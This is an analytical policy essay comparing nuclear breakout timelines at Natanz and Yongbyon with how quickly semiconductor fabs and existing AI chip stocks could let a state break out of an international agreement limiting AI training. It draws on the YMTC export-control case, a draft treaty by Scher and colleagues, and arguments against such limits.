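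Neither shortage would completely stop a determined government. Consumer graphics cards do the same kind of arithmetic with ordinary memory chips mounted on a circuit board around the processor. Accelerators built that way would spend more time waiting for data, and training a large model would take more of them, but any competent electronics factory could assemble the boards.

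## Where does the comparison of nuclear sites and chip fabs hold?

The nuclear cases are a fair guide to which fabs would restart quickly, but a poor one to what would happen after the restart. A fab takes months longer than a centrifuge plant to change its output, because each wafer takes so long to process. But once chips start to come out, one large fab could make enough for a very big AI training run in about a week, whereas Iran's centrifuges under the 2015 deal would have needed about a year to make enough uranium for one bomb. A state that has kept its existing AI chips might not need the fab at all.

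### Four pairings

Each condition an agreement might leave a fab in has a rough counterpart at Natanz or Yongbyon. A fab's restart time ends when the first accelerators are finished.

| Condition of the fab | Nearest nuclear case | Restart time in that case | Time the fab evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running under a cap | Natanz, 2019 | Days | At once if it makes accelerators, 15–26 weeks if it makes phone chips |
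| Shut and sealed, with upkeep | Yongbyon, 2003 | 5 weeks for reprocessing, 11 for the reactor | 16–34 weeks |
| Machines removed but stored nearby | Yongbyon, disabled in 2007–08 | 11 days to 8 weeks for reprocessing, 5–9.5 months for the reactor | 4–8 months for a few machines, 11–13 months at best for all of them |
| Unfinished | Yongbyon's 50-megawatt reactor | Never ran | 15–24 months, with foreign suppliers |

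Iran passed its enrichment limit within days of the deadline it had set because Natanz had never stopped enriching. A fab that makes accelerators up to a quota could exceed the quota just as easily. The comparison is weaker when the fab has to change its product. A centrifuge plant can adjust within hours, but a wafer takes months to finish, so a phone-chip line that switched to accelerators would not produce any for months.

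Restarting a sealed fab could take anywhere from the two weeks NXP planned to the 82 days Renesas needed after the 2011 earthquake. Making and packaging the chips would take another 14 to 22 weeks. The machines might therefore restart about as fast as Yongbyon's reactor did, with the chips following months later. But those fabs were stopped for weeks, while Yongbyon was stopped for eight years, and nobody knows how well a carefully kept fab would age.

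A sealed fab could also hold a stock of part-finished material, much as a reactor site does in its spent fuel pond. A line that starts 20,000 wafers a month and takes 56 to 113 days to finish each one holds roughly 37,000 to 74,000 part-finished wafers at a time. If a tenth of them carried permitted accelerators, with 27 good chips per wafer, the line would contain 100,000 to 200,000 unfinished accelerators. Renesas did ship wafers that were part-way through its line when the 2021 fire broke out. Plutonium survives years of storage, but it is much less certain that part-finished wafers would.

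The comparison holds best for a fab that has lost some of its machines. After losing 23 machines in the fire, Renesas needed 29 to 97 days to recover. Adding the time to make and package chips gives four to eight months, compared with five to nine and a half months for North Korea's disabled reactor. However, Renesas had a lot of outside help, and North Korea had stored its parts on site. If a fab's machines had left the country, dismantlement would be the right comparison. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think a country might need "a decade or more" to build AI infrastructure if the world had decommissioned both its AI chips and the industry that makes them.

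The unfinished reactor is a poor comparison for an unfinished fab. The reactor's suppliers had closed or moved on, whereas the companies that make a fab's machines still make them for other customers. An unfinished fab is mostly an empty building, and going by TSMC's record, it would reach volume production 15 to 24 months after the machines start to arrive. The reactor would be a good comparison for a state that could not buy the machines, because that state might never finish its fab.

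### Commercial production and idleness

Commercial production makes a fab faster to misuse. Yongbyon's staff maintained an idle reactor for eight years while it produced nothing. A phone-chip fab keeps its engineers in practice and its machines in repair because customers pay for the chips. Its owners also have commercial reasons to buy better machines and move to a finer process, either of which would speed up a later switch to accelerators. Iran had a much weaker civilian case for its newest centrifuges, so outsiders were quicker to treat them as a warning.

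Civilian use also makes a breach harder to see. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is easy to recognise and has one use, but the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the building around it may be full of trade secrets. Daley places large computing clusters between the two. A fab is probably closer to the fermenter, since its process recipes are among the most valuable secrets in industry and the inspectors might come from a competitor's country.

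Scher and colleagues are not quite consistent about how easily an inspector could recognise a forbidden chip. They write that it is difficult to tell what a chip does from the outside, but elsewhere that AI chips are easy to distinguish from phone chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. Both statements can be true if inspectors may open the package or look at the design. A state could still avoid the most obvious sign by fitting ordinary memory, though the chip would be slower.

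Inspectors benefit from the long time it takes to make a chip. If they recognise a forbidden set of masks on the day the first wafer starts, they have 14 weeks or more before anyone holds a finished accelerator. At Natanz in 2022, they would have had about a week before there was enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. Inspectors lose this advantage if the state expels them first, as North Korea did, because a fab gives off no steam plume that changes with the product and would let outside observers tell what it is making.

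Idleness, by contrast, makes a fab slower to restart. A cleanroom needs constant power and maintenance even when the fab is shut, so an idle fab may be more like Yongbyon's corroded fluorination line than its small reactor. A government that wanted to keep the option of restarting would have to keep paying to run the cleanroom, and others could see this from the fab's electricity use.

### The toolmakers leave YMTC

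Fabs also depend on foreign machines, parts, chemicals and engineers far more than Yongbyon ever did. The best test of how much this matters began in October 2022, when new American rules cut off Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), the Wuhan company that is China's leading maker of NAND memory.

The rules barred Chinese firms from buying advanced chipmaking equipment or employing American citizens without a licence. Within a week, the American toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research had begun or were preparing to withdraw their staff from YMTC, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*. Toolmakers often station staff in a customer's fab to fine-tune the process. SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker* reports that dozens left and that the suppliers paused upgrades to installed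 machines. The ban on new equipment applied to NAND with 128 or more layers of memory cells, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*.

YMTC did not stop production, and one of Bloomberg's sources expected it to keep some lines going on stockpiled components. About a year later, the company was urgently asking Chinese firms to copy parts for its Lam machines, including electrostatic chucks, which hold the wafer still during etching and wear out, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. A source told the newspaper that yields would gradually fall without maintenance and spare parts, and that this could threaten the company's survival. State-backed investors had put $7 billion into YMTC earlier that year.

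YMTC survived and grew. In the second quarter of 2026 it shipped 14% of the world's NAND, behind only Samsung and SK hynix, according to research firm Counterpoint's figures in China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026). It was mass-producing chips with 267 layers, more than twice the threshold for the American ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC breaks into the top three NAND makers for the first time*. More than half the equipment in its third Wuhan fab, due to open late in 2026, is Chinese. The company wants up to 70% in a fourth fab, according to Wang (2026) in *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab*. But its most advanced products still depend on foreign machines, according to Li (2026) in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*.

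YMTC was only partly cut off. It looked for companies outside the United States to service its machines, and an agreement enforced by every supplier country would have barred those companies from doing so. YMTC also makes memory chips, which need less advanced lithography than leading accelerators. There is no public figure for how far its yields fell in 2023, or for how much larger the company would be if the American engineers had stayed.

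Even so, losing its suppliers hurt YMTC over a year or more, as parts wore out, while a phone-chip line needs only 15 to 26 weeks to deliver its first accelerators. A government planning to break an agreement could stockpile a year's spare parts beforehand, much as YMTC had stockpiled components. Dependence on foreign suppliers would therefore do little to slow a capped fab's first few months of forbidden output. It would matter far more to a fab that had lost its machines, because spare parts can't replace a missing lithography system.

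Its effect also fades over a long agreement. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites estimates that the West's hold over such chokepoints has a half-life of five to ten years. If that is right and the decay is exponential, between an eighth and about a third of the advantage would remain after fifteen years, the period for which the Iran deal capped enrichment. The growing share of Chinese machines at YMTC is consistent with this.

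### How many chips make a bomb's worth?

Judging by the numbers, a fab would take only a little longer than a centrifuge plant to become dangerous. It should take longer because a bomb needs a few kilograms of material, whereas one accelerator is of little use for training a large model.

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, known as FLOP. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators would take two years to reach that limit, under realistic but favourable conditions. That is about 11,700 days of work for one chip, so

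chips needed = 11,700 × (size of run ÷ 10²⁴) ÷ days available

The table assumes a state has 100 days for the run. The last column also assumes a fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month, makes only accelerators as fast as an H100, and gets 27 working chips from each wafer.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips needed | Wafers | Fab time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 117 | 5 | 10 minutes |
| 10²⁵ | 1,170 | 43 | Under 2 hours |
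| 10²⁶ | 11,700 | 430 | 16 hours |
| 10²⁷ | 117,000 | 4,300 | About a week |
| 10²⁸ | 1.2 million | 43,000 | About 2 months |

These are the shortest times the fab could achieve. Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory would probably limit its output, and a state would also need a data centre with enough power and fast connections between the chips. At a tenth of the output, the fab would take about two months to make the chips for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, still far less than the 11.6 months Natanz would have needed for one significant quantity under the deal. The need for thousands of chips protects against small, secret clusters much better than against a large declared fab.

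A larger difficulty is that nobody knows which row of the table is the dangerous one. Physics fixes roughly how much material a bomb needs, but Scher and colleagues concede that no one can say what scale of training produces dangerous abilities. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, as if the critical mass of the uranium enriched at Natanz shrank by two-thirds every year. After four years at that rate, a model that had needed 117,000 chips for 100 days would need about 1,400 for the same 100 days.

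The products also differ. Weapons-grade uranium is hard to find once somebody has moved it, but the supply is limited, whereas a trained model is a file that its owner can copy. Daley argues that a system which detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model gives governments "information, not a warning". The response-time formula used earlier must therefore count time only until the training run finishes, well before anyone uses the model.

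### The chips already in use

A state that keeps its accelerators can start a large training run before its fabs produce any new ones. Scher and colleagues regard data centres with more than 100,000 H100-class chips as hard to hide, and note that many of them are public knowledge. One such site could pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and complete a run of 10²⁷ in about 17 weeks. If the government ordered a phone-chip fab to switch to accelerators on the day the run started, the first new chips would arrive between week 15 and week 26, too late to contribute much to the run, and possibly too late to contribute at all.

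Existing chips therefore play the same role as the 8,000 fuel rods at Yongbyon in 2003 and Iran's 60% uranium by 2022. An agreement that limits fabs but leaves large data centres running only limits how quickly a state can add to its chips. That limit matters for training runs too large for the existing chips, and for states with few chips.

The comparison with fuel rods weakens over time, which favours the agreement. Scher and colleagues give AI chips a working life of only a few years, while the plutonium in the rods would have been usable for centuries. If new production only replaced worn-out chips, the stock would not grow, and if production stopped, the stock would shrink. Monitoring the chips is also easier than confiscating them, because monitored chips can keep doing permitted work. Inspectors similarly monitored Iran's low-enriched uranium, measuring it every day, but this did not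 stop Iran from enriching further once it had decided to.

Chips would be harder to count than fuel rods. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. They respond to the objection that new production will soon far exceed the existing stock by arguing that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They are right about the first run, but the objection is stronger over several years, because a 20,000-wafer fab making only accelerators could in theory match a stock of a million chips in about two months.

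### An AI pause modelled on the Iran deal

A proposal published online in September 2026, before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, would apply the Iran deal's breakout time directly to AI. It would set its limit on AI models low enough that a skilled, well-funded team starting from permitted models would still need two to three years to reach gravely dangerous ones, such as models that improve themselves without human help or that help people make new viruses. Regulators could lower the limit if someone leaked a better algorithm. They could also ration chips or order companies to delete their most advanced models.

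The author concedes that a better AI model helps researchers build its successor, whereas enriched uranium doesn't help to enrich more. The target is therefore two to three years, in the hope that the real figure is at least one. The author also counts the chip industry's monopolies as an advantage, since several countries can supply centrifuge parts but only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines.

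An agreement would have to limit a state's stock to about 16,000 H100-class chips for a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP to take two years. This limit resembles the cap on Natanz's centrifuges, and could work if inspectors found any other chips the state had. But a fab that kept running would undermine it. Suppose a state had no accelerators but had a phone-chip fab that could process 20,000 wafers a month. It would finish its first accelerators after 15 to 26 weeks and have 117,000 of them one week after that. The training run would then take 14 weeks, for a total of 30 to 41 weeks, or seven to nine and a half months. If packaging limited chip output to a tenth of this rate, the total would be nine to eleven and a half months.

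A large working fab is compatible with a breakout time of about one year at best, as in the Iran deal, but not two or three years, unless the dangerous run is much bigger than 10²⁷ FLOP. To reach the author's target, an agreement would probably have to remove machines as well as limit chips. ASML's monopoly would then be very useful. It is much less useful against a fab that already has its machines, as YMTC's experience suggests, and SMIC has reached 7 nm without any EUV machines.

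The proposal's adjustable limit improves on the Iran deal, whose caps stayed fixed while Iran's engineers kept learning. It is unclear whether governments would accept an authority that could order them to delete models already in daily use, since Iran never had to give up something that millions of its people relied on.

### A treaty that keeps the fabs

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, is far more detailed. The United States and China would lead a coalition that monitors every stage of making AI chips, from the memory to the finished server. States would declare all clusters of more than 16 H100-class chips within 120 days, and inspectors would check what those clusters were doing. Fabs could keep making AI chips under supervision, and the two leading governments could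 cap yearly output so that no country built up enough capacity for what the draft calls "rapid breakout".

The draft would close a fab that nobody could monitor, but its rule for a fab that changes its product is weaker. Monitoring ends if the owners repurpose the fab under satisfactory supervision, just as it does after dismantlement. But a line that switches from accelerators to phone chips at the same process node keeps its machines and staff, and perhaps its old masks, and could return to accelerators within a few months. Another clause covers fabs "potentially producing" AI chips, which could keep such a line under inspection, depending on how the detailed rules defined the term.

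The draft also plans for a state leaving, which the nuclear treaties did poorly. A departing state would have to give twelve months' notice and use that time to send its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines abroad or make them permanently useless. If it complied, its buildings would be left without that equipment. North Korea shows that a state might not comply. It gave one day's notice and kept everything, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the threat of sanctions did not stop it.

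Stronger options have been proposed. The United States and China could each install switches that let the other permanently disable its clusters, or every new chip could need a licence that several governments renew. States could also place their main AI infrastructure in third countries, where others could seize it. This last idea resembles what sending Yongbyon's fuel rods abroad before the agreement failed would have been, and it deals with the existing stock of chips better than any clause about notice. But switches and licences would do nothing about the fabs, because a state that had left the agreement could make new chips without them.

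Scher and colleagues considered closing the supply chain instead. They accept that their plan gives others less time to react, but prefer it because the chips are useful and because they think monitoring backed by the will to enforce it would be enough. Iran is a warning that this will may be lacking, since monitoring worked there for years while governments hesitated to act on the reports. Enforcement would be harder still under the draft, because it requires the United States and China, the two countries best able to break out, to agree on any joint action.

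### The case against limits

Dodge, who studies nuclear policy at an American think tank, and Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, reject the whole approach. They call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. They see AI as a general-purpose capability, with countries competing over the industrial base of computing power, fabs, talent and energy behind it. The same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no change in inventory. They also expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules. They would rather see the United States and its allies deny China chips, tools and know-how, and move as fast as they can.

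Much of the evidence above supports those who doubt the comparison. Fabs use the same machines for commercial and forbidden production, no fixed number of chips corresponds to a bomb, and a trained model contains no material for inspectors to weigh. A limit on accelerators would also deprive a country of useful output every day, so its government would be more tempted to abandon the limit than one that had given up weapons-grade uranium, which has almost no civilian market.

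Their argument is weaker for fabs than for models, though. Chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories, and the policy of denial that Dodge and Hochberg favour depends on tracking them, just as a treaty would. They describe three men charged in Singapore over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese organisations that tried to rent access to such chips through the cloud. These cases are good evidence that controls can be evaded, but they count against export bans at least as much as against agreements. So does the success of YMTC, which now outsells its American rivals in NAND by volume despite US efforts to hold it back.

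The contrast with nuclear technology is also weaker than they suggest, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets countries run plants that could make bomb material. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest inspection system for each of nonproliferation, arms limits and test bans, although weaker predecessors had missed serious violations. He concluded that checking AI training would be no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors had managed, if governments first developed ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and started with a limited system they could expand. He was writing in 2023 and only about verification, and he did not claim that governments would want an agreement.

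The lack of a shared interest is the more serious objection, even for those who reject Dodge and Hochberg's remedy. Daley, who favours monitoring, calls the analogy between nuclear arms control and AI "methodological, not strategic". Inspection methods carry over, but some arms agreements rested on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it. If a lead in AI might become a permanent monopoly, the leading country has much less reason to accept limits, or even to warn its rival.

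That would also change how an agreement ended. Iran broke its limits in small steps because it wanted the other side to come back. A government that expected a lasting advantage from getting there first would have little reason to do the same. It would probably prepare its masks, spare parts and memory in advance, and switch its fabs and data centres on the same day.
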